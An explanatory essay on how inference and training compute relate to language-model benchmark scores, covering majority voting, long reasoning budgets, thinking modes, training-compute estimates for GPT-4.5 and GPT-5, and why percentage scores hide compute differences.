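One long chain takes more compute than several shorter answers with the same total length. The usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token leaves out part of the work of attention, in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. That work grows with the square of the length. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) estimate that it makes up about 12% of compute at 4,000 tokens, 35% at 16,000 and over half at 32,000 for three typical models. If the share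 is exactly half at 32,000 tokens, doubling the length doubles one half of the compute and quadruples the other, so one 64,000-token chain takes three times the compute of a 32,000-token chain. Two separate 32,000-token answers take only twice as much.

### Majority voting

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently and submits the more frequent choice, at least three of the five answers have to be right. The chance of that is

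10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

so voting raises 60% to 68%. On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, voting lowers its chance to 32%. With 101 votes, the two figures become about 98% and 2%. On an exam with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average score stays at 50% however many votes the model gets.

Voting works better when wrong answers vary. In a mathematics problem with many possible answers, the model might make a different mistake each time. Two correct answers out of five then win, because each wrong answer gets only one vote. The table compares five-vote results when the wrong answers are all the same and when they are all different, with ties broken at random.

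| Chance that one answer is correct | After voting, if all wrong answers agree | After voting, if all wrong answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 34% |
| 40% | 32% | 71% |
| 60% | 68% | 93% |

As the number of votes grows, the score levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this kind of voting as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting. The model samples varied solutions, because always choosing the most likely next token would tend to produce the same solution every time. The method needs no extra training or second model, and it improved all four language models tested on every task. Minerva's results also relied on it.

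Later results suggest that voting helps most when a model's score is neither very low nor very high. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers added 4 points to GPT-4o's score of 9.3%, 28 points to the 55.5% of a 7B model distilled from R1, and 7 points to R1's own 79.8%. Voting adds little when a model's most common answer is usually wrong or when the model already answers most questions correctly.

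*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, which came with a public release of 1.4 million sampled answers, includes a larger test in which 20 model configurations each answered 120 questions from four mathematics contests 80 times. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the best single-answer score, 75.6%. Voting over all 80 answers raised this to 78.3%, a gain of less than 3 points for 80 times the compute. At least one of its 80 answers was correct on 110 of the 120 questions, but the vote was correct on only 94. On the other 16, a wrong answer appeared at least as often as the correct one.

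Choosing the answer with the highest average token probability did much worse. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 65.8% as the number of samples grew, because each new sample could be a wrong answer with a higher average probability than the others.

A second model can also grade the candidates. On 186 newer contest problems, the researchers had Qwen3.6 grade the reasoning in each answer without seeing the answer key, then submitted the answer with the highest grade. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 81.7% at high reasoning effort, although 93.5% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 80 candidates. Across the four configurations tested, the grader did not pick a correct answer that was among the candidates on 8% to 16% of the problems. Grading also used additional compute.

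A rule for choosing among a model's candidate answers can't help when all of them are wrong. In a separate test on 3,600 graduate-level questions, gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort failed 650 questions on all 80 attempts.

### Small models with long reasoning

In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues argued that well-allocated inference compute can improve a model more than additional parameters. Whether it does depends on the difficulty of the questions. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, which draws on their work, extra compute has little effect on questions that are too easy or so hard that correct solutions rarely appear. Adjusting the number of samples to the difficulty of each question can work better than using the same number for every question.

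Prucs and colleagues tested 19 open models with one answer per question and estimated the FLOP that each answer took. The table gives accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH (500 problems) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7% | 49.0% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50.0% | 52.0% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 76.7% | 63.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
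| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 53.3% | 63.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.3% | 71.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43.3% | 55.0% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 56.6% | 68.6% | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 80.0% | 70.7% | 95.4% | 92.9% |

On GPQA Diamond, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with long reasoning matched the 30-billion-parameter version without it, and on AIME it scored 23 points higher. Although the 30-billion model is much larger, it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it takes no more compute per token than the small one.

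Gemma 3 27B is a better comparison because it uses all its parameters for every token. Ignoring attention, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 can generate nearly seven times as many tokens as Gemma with the same compute. Prucs and colleagues report that small models with long reasoning often matched models of 30 billion parameters or more at a lower total cost. The models were also trained differently, so the length of their reasoning explains only part of this result.

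That problem affects the three gpt-oss-20b rows less because they share the same parameters. Raising reasoning effort from low to high added 37 points on AIME, or 11 questions. It added 16 points on GPQA Diamond, most of them between low and medium effort, and less than one on GSM8K. Longer reasoning therefore stops improving scores sooner on an easy exam.

Prucs and colleagues find that, across all their models, scores on GSM8K and MATH level off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, while those on AIME and GPQA Diamond continue to rise at higher compute. But each point on their charts is a different model or setting, so the curves don't predict what any one model would score with a larger budget.

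They also found that 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, and concluded that models waste compute on problems beyond their ability. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear even if extra reasoning always helped, because models take longer on harder questions and get them wrong more often.

Some of the researchers' scores are far below those the developers published. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against a published 68.9%, and a model distilled from a later version of R1 got 50.0% on AIME 2025, against a published 76.3%. The researchers used the same settings for every model, including a small penalty on repeated words, which may have suited some models badly. The models with these low scores probably look less efficient on the charts than they are.

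### Budgets of millions of tokens

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The token limit for each attempt at a question ranged from 5 million to 30 million, depending on the benchmark.

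Three of the benchmarks resemble written exams. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level academic questions in many subjects. FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems. The model can run programs to solve them and must submit its answer as code. HealthBench scores replies to health conversations against checklists written by physicians and gives partial credit. The researchers used its hard subset.

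No model could hold millions of tokens in its context, so whenever the text grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary. The budget counted the text a model read as well as the text it wrote, so a budget of 5 million tokens allowed fewer than 5 million tokens of new reasoning.

After each submission, the model could revise its answer or try another approach, up to 999 times. In one condition, the program confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned. A separate model ended the attempt if it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. Each model made five attempts per question in each condition.

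The table shows how much the average score rose between a typical published budget and the cap in this study.

| Exam | Questions | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

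Averaged over both conditions, scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, 6 on HLE and 0.1 on HealthBench. All three gains are well below the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord read from o1's AIME chart, though the exams differ and the token counts here include tokens that the models only read. The gains also varied widely between models. The FrontierMath set had only 12 questions, so a gain of 12 points is one or two more problems solved.

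The models seldom used the whole token budget. Without feedback, 98% of attempts on HLE ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and 2% ran out of tokens. Scores for five of the six models leveled off before the 5-million-token cap, so a higher cap would probably have changed little under the same rules. On HealthBench, scores for all six leveled off within the first 16,000 tokens.

### The effect of feedback

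Feedback mattered most on HLE. The reported gains imply that models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission. After further submissions, the score rose to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong and letting it try again gives it an advantage that exam candidates don't have. The feedback rules out one answer and shows that the model should keep searching. On a four-option question, a model with no knowledge would be certain to succeed within four submissions by trying each option, which is why McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE. AIME was not in their study, but 999 submissions would be enough to try all but one of its possible answers.

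The condition without feedback also differs somewhat from an exam, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The 33% is therefore closer to pass@k than to a score with one answer per question. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

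Feedback is more realistic for work that can be checked automatically, such as a program that has to pass tests or a proof that software can verify. For such work, the higher score may be more useful.

McFadyen and colleagues also calculated scores with the budget divided among ten separate attempts, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. This gives a pass@10 score rather than an exam score. On HLE, it raised the score at the cap from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, about a third of one problem, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. FrontierMath problems seem to need sustained work, while a fresh start helps on many HLE questions.

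### Differences between model generations

Newer models usually scored higher at the largest budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues looked separately at how many questions a model could solve in at least two attempts, how often it solved those questions, and how many tokens it needed.

Most of the improvement comes from newer releases solving more of the problems and succeeding more often on the ones they can solve. In the researchers' statistical model of FrontierMath results, the share of average-difficulty problems that a release could solve at least twice rose by about 63 percentage points from the oldest release to the newest. The success rate on problems a release could solve rose by about 61 points. The corresponding increases on HLE were 19 and 22 points. Neither exam showed a clear change in the number of tokens needed per solution.

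On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early as the token budget grew, while the later ones generally continued to improve. A larger budget doesn't help an older model that has no workable approach to a problem. A newer model may have an approach that takes many tokens to carry out, so a small budget hides part of its advantage.

Of the three exams, FrontierMath, HLE and HealthBench, only FrontierMath gives evidence that newer models gain more from each extra token. The researchers measured how much a model's score rose per tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where it began to solve questions until its score leveled off, and compared this slope with the models' release dates. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the newer model had the steeper slope in 12 pairs on FrontierMath, 8 on HLE and 7 on HealthBench. Chance alone would give about half the pairs. Even the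 FrontierMath result is weak evidence, since a random ordering of six models would produce 12 or more such pairs about 7% of the time. The FrontierMath problems are also public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

### Thinking switched on and off

Like Epoch AI's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with thinking on and off. It uses 10,012 questions from examinations for teachers in the United States, China and India. Most questions have fixed answers, and two language models graded the rest, including essays and lesson plans. The table gives the average score over all questions for the Qwen models that were tested in both modes.

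| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Change (points) | Reduction in lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.3% | 83.9% | +7.6 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.8% | 87.1% | +7.3 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 84.8% | 90.8% | +6.0 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90.4% | 94.1% | +3.7 | 39% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 86.2% | 91.4% | +5.2 | 38% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85.1% | 85.2% | +0.1 | 1% |

Larger Qwen3.5 models gained fewer points from thinking, but they also had fewer points left to gain. At every size, thinking recovered about a third or more of the points that models missed without it, so the smaller gains don't show that larger models benefit less.

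The overall gain of 0.1 points reported for Qwen3.6 35B is hard to believe. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report that thinking improved the model in 18 of 20 groups of questions, including by 26.1 points on the mathematics questions from the American exams. Gains that widespread should have raised its overall score much more, so one of the two sets of results is probably wrong.

Thinking raised the Qwen3.5 models' scores on basic literacy and knowledge by 4.5 to 10.8 points and on subject-specific questions by 4.0 to 7.9, but changed their scores on general teaching principles by no more than 1.3 points in either direction. It lowered Qwen3.6 35B's score on the Chinese questions about teaching principles by 2.1 points, although the model wrote about 4,500 more characters per question. Thinking may help less with teaching principles because choosing how to respond to a struggling pupil offers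 fewer intermediate steps to check than a calculation does.

### The cost of longer answers

Providers usually charge by the token, so thinking costs more even when the price per token stays the same. Li and colleagues list Qwen3.6 35B at $1 per million output tokens in both modes. On the American mathematics questions, thinking added 3,831 characters per answer. That is roughly 1,000 tokens at four characters per token, and cost about a tenth of a cent. If the reported gain of 26.1 points is right, each point gained on a 100-question exam cost about 0.4 cents. On the American questions about teaching principles, the model wrote even more and gained only 0.9 points, so each point cost about 16 cents.

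At GPT-5.2's list price of $14 per million output tokens, a single attempt at one HLE question would cost 90 cents with the AI Security Institute's budget of 64,000 tokens and $70 with its budget of 5 million. The real cost would be lower, because few attempts reached the cap and providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

Whether the cost of a given score falls over time is harder to establish. Prucs and colleagues report rising efficiency from mid-2023 to mid-2025, but their measure is poorly suited to the question. They divide a model's average accuracy by the logarithm of the FLOP it uses per question:

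efficiency = average accuracy / log₁₀(average FLOP per question)

A model that scores 50% with 10¹⁵ FLOP has an efficiency of 50/15 = 3.3, where 15 is the base-10 logarithm of the compute. One that scores 60% with 10¹⁷ FLOP has an efficiency of 60/17 = 3.5, so it counts as more efficient despite using 100 times the compute. The measure mostly tracks accuracy, so it can rise even when each answer takes more compute.

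Counting the tokens that models need for questions they can solve is more informative. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the newest models needed about half as many output tokens as the oldest to reach a good answer on HealthBench, but they found no clear reduction on HLE or FrontierMath. Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts suggests a larger reduction, with o3 reaching o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

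Token counts leave out changes in the price per token, which can matter far more. On the teaching exams, Qwen3.5 9B with thinking scored 87.1% at a list price of $0.15 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 scored 85.0% at $14. Qwen3.5 9B would have to write more than 90 times as many tokens to cost as much. But this compares only two models, on exams where both do well, so it doesn't show that the price of solving a FrontierMath problem has fallen at the same rate.

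## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: comparing models with unequal training compute

Up to GPT-4, each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before and scored higher on exams, so ranking the models by compute would also have ranked them by score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February as its largest chat model. GPT-5 still scored 14 points higher than GPT-4.5 on GPQA.

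### Estimates of the two models' compute

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, the total is between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of about nine, but the true ratio could be as low as 2 or as high as 40.

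Other estimates are similar. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimates ten times GPT-4's compute, assuming five times the parameters and twice the data, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI system architect who recalled "aiming for another 10x jump" and needing more compute than one cluster could supply. A reader's comment on the essay *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* implies a somewhat higher figure, 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

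The evidence on GPT-5's compute is more indirect, because Epoch AI infers it from OpenAI's incentives. Until late 2024, pretraining a typical model took about 100 times as much compute as post-training it. Reasoning training then let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

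OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the practice data, since reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a larger model. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

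Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also points to a shortage of chips. Training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, and at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for about three months. The shortage explains why GPT-5 did not use 100 times as much training compute as GPT-4, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. The chip estimates also come from an Epoch AI analyst, so the article is not independent support.

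A rough calculation suggests that Epoch AI is probably right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5's base model took as much compute as GPT-4o, and OpenAI used the same amount again for reinforcement learning, the total would be 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That overlaps only slightly with the range for GPT-4.5. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of GPT-5's base model, and if it is larger than assumed here, GPT-5 could have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

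The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, it is also unclear whether to count that model's compute, as with the models distilled from R1.

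### Scores on AIME and GPQA

The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), and the last from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Tools | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no reasoning mode | not stated | 9.3% | – | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | no reasoning mode | not stated | 36.7% | – | 71.4% |
| o3-mini | high | not stated | 87.3% | – | 79.7% |
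| GPT-5 | high | none | – | 94.6% | 85.7% |

GPT-5's GPQA score is for the Diamond subset, but OpenAI did not specify the subset for the other three scores. The AIME scores for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 come from different years, so they aren't directly comparable. But the difference between years is probably small compared with the gap between the models, because OpenAI later listed o3-mini at 86.5% on AIME 2025. It also listed o3-mini at 77.0% on GPQA Diamond without tools, 2.7 points below its earlier GPQA score.

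### More pretraining with similar post-training

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought, and OpenAI tuned both with supervised examples and human feedback. GPT-4.5 scored 17.8 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, 27.4 points higher on AIME (about eight more questions), and about 24 points higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. More pretraining still seems to raise scores when post-training is similar.

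The gain in scores per tenfold increase in compute is far less certain. On GPQA, the gain is about 19 points if GPT-4.5 used nine times GPT-4o's compute, nearly 60 if it used twice as much, and 11 if it used 40 times as much. OpenAI also changed more than compute. It credits improvements in architecture and optimization, and it trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models, which it did not name. If those models included reasoning models, some of the AIME gain would come from distillation.

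tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used Meta's models to get a slope that depends less on such changes. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, so its methods had little time to improve between them. Extending their trend from GPT-4 by a factor of ten in compute predicts scores that GPT-4.5 matches or beats. However, GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and better methods may have made up for a weaker return on compute.

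### GPT-4.5 against o3-mini

o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by 51 points on AIME and 8 on GPQA with much less training compute. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's early reasoning models started from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini and added between 1% and 30% to the base model's compute. GPT-4o mini took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if o3-mini started from the full GPT-4o, its total would be at most 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still below the lowest figure for GPT-4.5.

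DeepSeek's R1 is a second case, and its compute is better documented. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, more than twice GPT-4.5's score, and the two models scored almost exactly the same on GPQA. GPT-4.5 used roughly 24 to 110 times as much compute as R1, even when R1's total includes the higher estimate for its reinforcement learning.

But the order depends on the exam. On SimpleQA, o3-mini scored only 15%, 47 points below GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also led by 4 points on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. GPT-4.5, the model with more pretraining compute, thus scored higher on tests of stored knowledge but far lower on contest mathematics.

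Other companies have also had disappointing results from larger training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, although the compute of the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had one of the largest runs but did not clearly beat its competitors. According to Transformer, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

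### Explanations for the reversal

Reasoning training and longer thinking can account for most of the reversal on mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that they give a roughly tenfold compute-equivalent gain, which would be enough to bring a model the size of GPT-4o level with GPT-4.5. A separate estimate comes from drawing an S-curve through the two models' scores on each benchmark, assuming that their compute differs by a factor of r. The curves reach the scores OpenAI first reported for o1 at about r^1.4 times GPT-4o's compute on GPQA Diamond (77.3%) and r^1.9 times on AIME (74.4%). If r is 9, the gain is about 20 times the compute on GPQA and 70 times on AIME.

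These figures are rough, because a curve through two points fits perfectly whatever the points are. If r is 2, both factors fall below 4. But o1 outscored GPT-4.5 on both exams, so if o1 started from GPT-4o, both factors must exceed r, whatever r is. The higher figure for AIME also fits Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gained four times as much from its largest thinking budget on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

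Inference compute contributes to the reversal, but its effect is hard to isolate. o3-mini and GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, while GPT-4.5 answered directly. GPT-5's minimal-effort setting would be fairer to compare, but OpenAI's launch tables give exam scores only at high effort. Voting over many GPT-4.5 answers would probably not have closed the gap on AIME, since voting barely helped GPT-4o. Longer thinking also doesn't explain GPT-5's lead over o3, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens.

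A large base model also makes each output token more expensive. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5 at $150 per million output tokens, and GPT-5 launched at $10. GPT-5 could write 7,500 tokens for the price of a 500-token answer from GPT-4.5.

Better training data could explain another part of GPT-5's lead. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, scored 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, 11 points above GPT-4o's GPQA score in the February table. Better text or distillation from a stronger model could have produced that score, and OpenAI has not disclosed which it used. The full GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, so GPT-4.5 still had the highest score among OpenAI's models without reasoning training.

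If o3-mini was built on GPT-4o mini, more efficient pretraining can't explain its lead, because OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably still in training. More efficient pretraining may have helped GPT-5, which came later, but how much depends on how fast pretraining methods improve.

### Yearly gains in training efficiency

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to compute efficiency growing 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual innovations on small models. Those tests and results from other papers together accounted for a less than 100-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or at most about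 1.5-fold a year. Ho et al.'s estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

The two results differ mainly because some improvements help more at larger scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes these improvements as changing the exponent of the scaling law, so the saving grows with compute. Tests on small models therefore underestimate the saving for large ones, and no single yearly figure applies to all models.

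Estimates also depend on which improvements they include. Ho and colleagues measured loss in predicting text, so their figure leaves out gains from post-training. Reasoning training alone raised scores on some exams about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, which is more than a typical year of progress in pretraining. An estimate based on AIME scores would therefore show a sudden jump in 2024, while one based on SimpleQA would show a much smaller change.

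If pretraining became three times as efficient in the year before GPT-5, this would reduce a ninefold difference in compute to an effective threefold difference. The efficiency gain could have contributed substantially to GPT-5's scores, but it would not have been enough by itself to match GPT-4.5.

### Exams near their ceiling

In August 2025, OpenAI published scores for three sizes of GPT-5 on AIME, GPQA Diamond and HLE. No model in the comparison used tools, and all ran at high reasoning effort except GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode.

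| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 85.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.1% | 82.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.2% | 71.2% | 8.7% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 83.3% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | 66.3% | 5.4% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, scored within 0.2 points of GPT-4.5 on GPQA, and its output tokens cost less than 1/300 as much. GPT-5 pro, which uses more inference compute, reached 88.4% on GPQA without tools.

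A better model has almost no room to score higher on AIME. GPT-5 led mini by 3.5 points, or about one question, which is less than the standard error of 4.1 points in GPT-5's score. The three sizes differ much more on HLE, where GPT-5 scored 1.5 times as high as mini and almost three times as high as nano.

Scores have risen further since then. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 reached 97.0% on AIME 2025, and Epoch AI considers GPQA saturated. Models still had plenty of room to improve on HLE in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, where they averaged about 24% on their first submission. That average includes models from 2025, so it understates the best model's performance.

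### Shrinking gaps on bounded scores

Fogelson and colleagues show that a percentage score must eventually hide differences in compute. They compare two developers who both benefit from better chips and training methods. One spends the same amount on every new model, while the other increases its spending exponentially. Suppose their effective compute, which takes those improvements into account, starts at C₀ and grows by factors of a and b a year, with b > a > 1. After t years, the gap between their scores is

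P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

where P gives the score for an amount of compute. If P never falls as compute rises and cannot exceed some maximum, both terms approach the same limit. The gap therefore shrinks to zero, even though the ratio of compute, (b/a)ᵗ, grows forever.

In an invented example, two developers' models both score 10% at first on an exam where guessing earns nothing. Effective compute grows threefold a year for the first developer and ninefold for the second. Each hundredfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 10.

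| Year | Ratio of compute | Fixed spending | Growing spending | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25% | 50% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 50% | 90% | 40 | 5 |
| 6 | 729 | 75% | 98.8% | 24 | 21 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 90% | 99.9% | 10 | 73 |

The gap in points peaks in year 4 and then shrinks, but the ratio of error rates keeps growing. So the same two models can seem to be converging or diverging, depending on the measure.

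Fogelson and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of an exam answer. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^−L, where L is the part of its loss that further training could remove. Its accuracy is then e^−LT, and when errors are rare the error rate ε is about LT. Since L falls as a power of compute, L = kC^−α, we get

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(kT)

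The left side has no maximum and rises linearly with log compute. With typical constants, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, so a model with ten times the compute makes about 30% fewer errors. On AIME, that would reduce an average of 2 wrong answers to 1.4, a difference that would be easy to miss in one run of the exam.

The formula assumes that tokens succeed or fail independently and that every answer key is correct. On a real exam, faulty questions keep the measured error rate above a minimum, so past some point even error rates stop distinguishing good models. The result also describes the long run, and the gap in points can widen for years before it closes, as the invented table shows.

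Small differences in error rate matter most when a task has many steps. If each step fails with probability ε, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps in a row. That is about 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy per step and about 690 for one with 99.9%, although the two would score less than a point apart on an exam that tests single steps.

### Missing compute figures for 2026

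Extending the score curve to the closed frontier models of 2026 would require an estimate of each model's training compute that doesn't rely on its exam scores. Such estimates are hard to get, as they were for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, whose developers did not disclose training compute. Reinforcement learning has made them harder, because parameters and pretraining tokens no longer determine most of a model's total training compute.

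Some published compute figures for closed models are unsuitable for this comparison because they were inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, a low-precision estimate that Epoch imputed in this way. Plotting the model's scores against that estimate would be circular, since unusually good post-training would raise the compute estimate along with the scores, and the scores would then look typical for that amount of compute.

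The UK AI Security Institute avoided the problem by comparing models by release date, which is public. This comparison can show that newer models score higher, but not how much of the improvement came from compute, because it combines the effects of more pretraining, better methods and more reinforcement learning.
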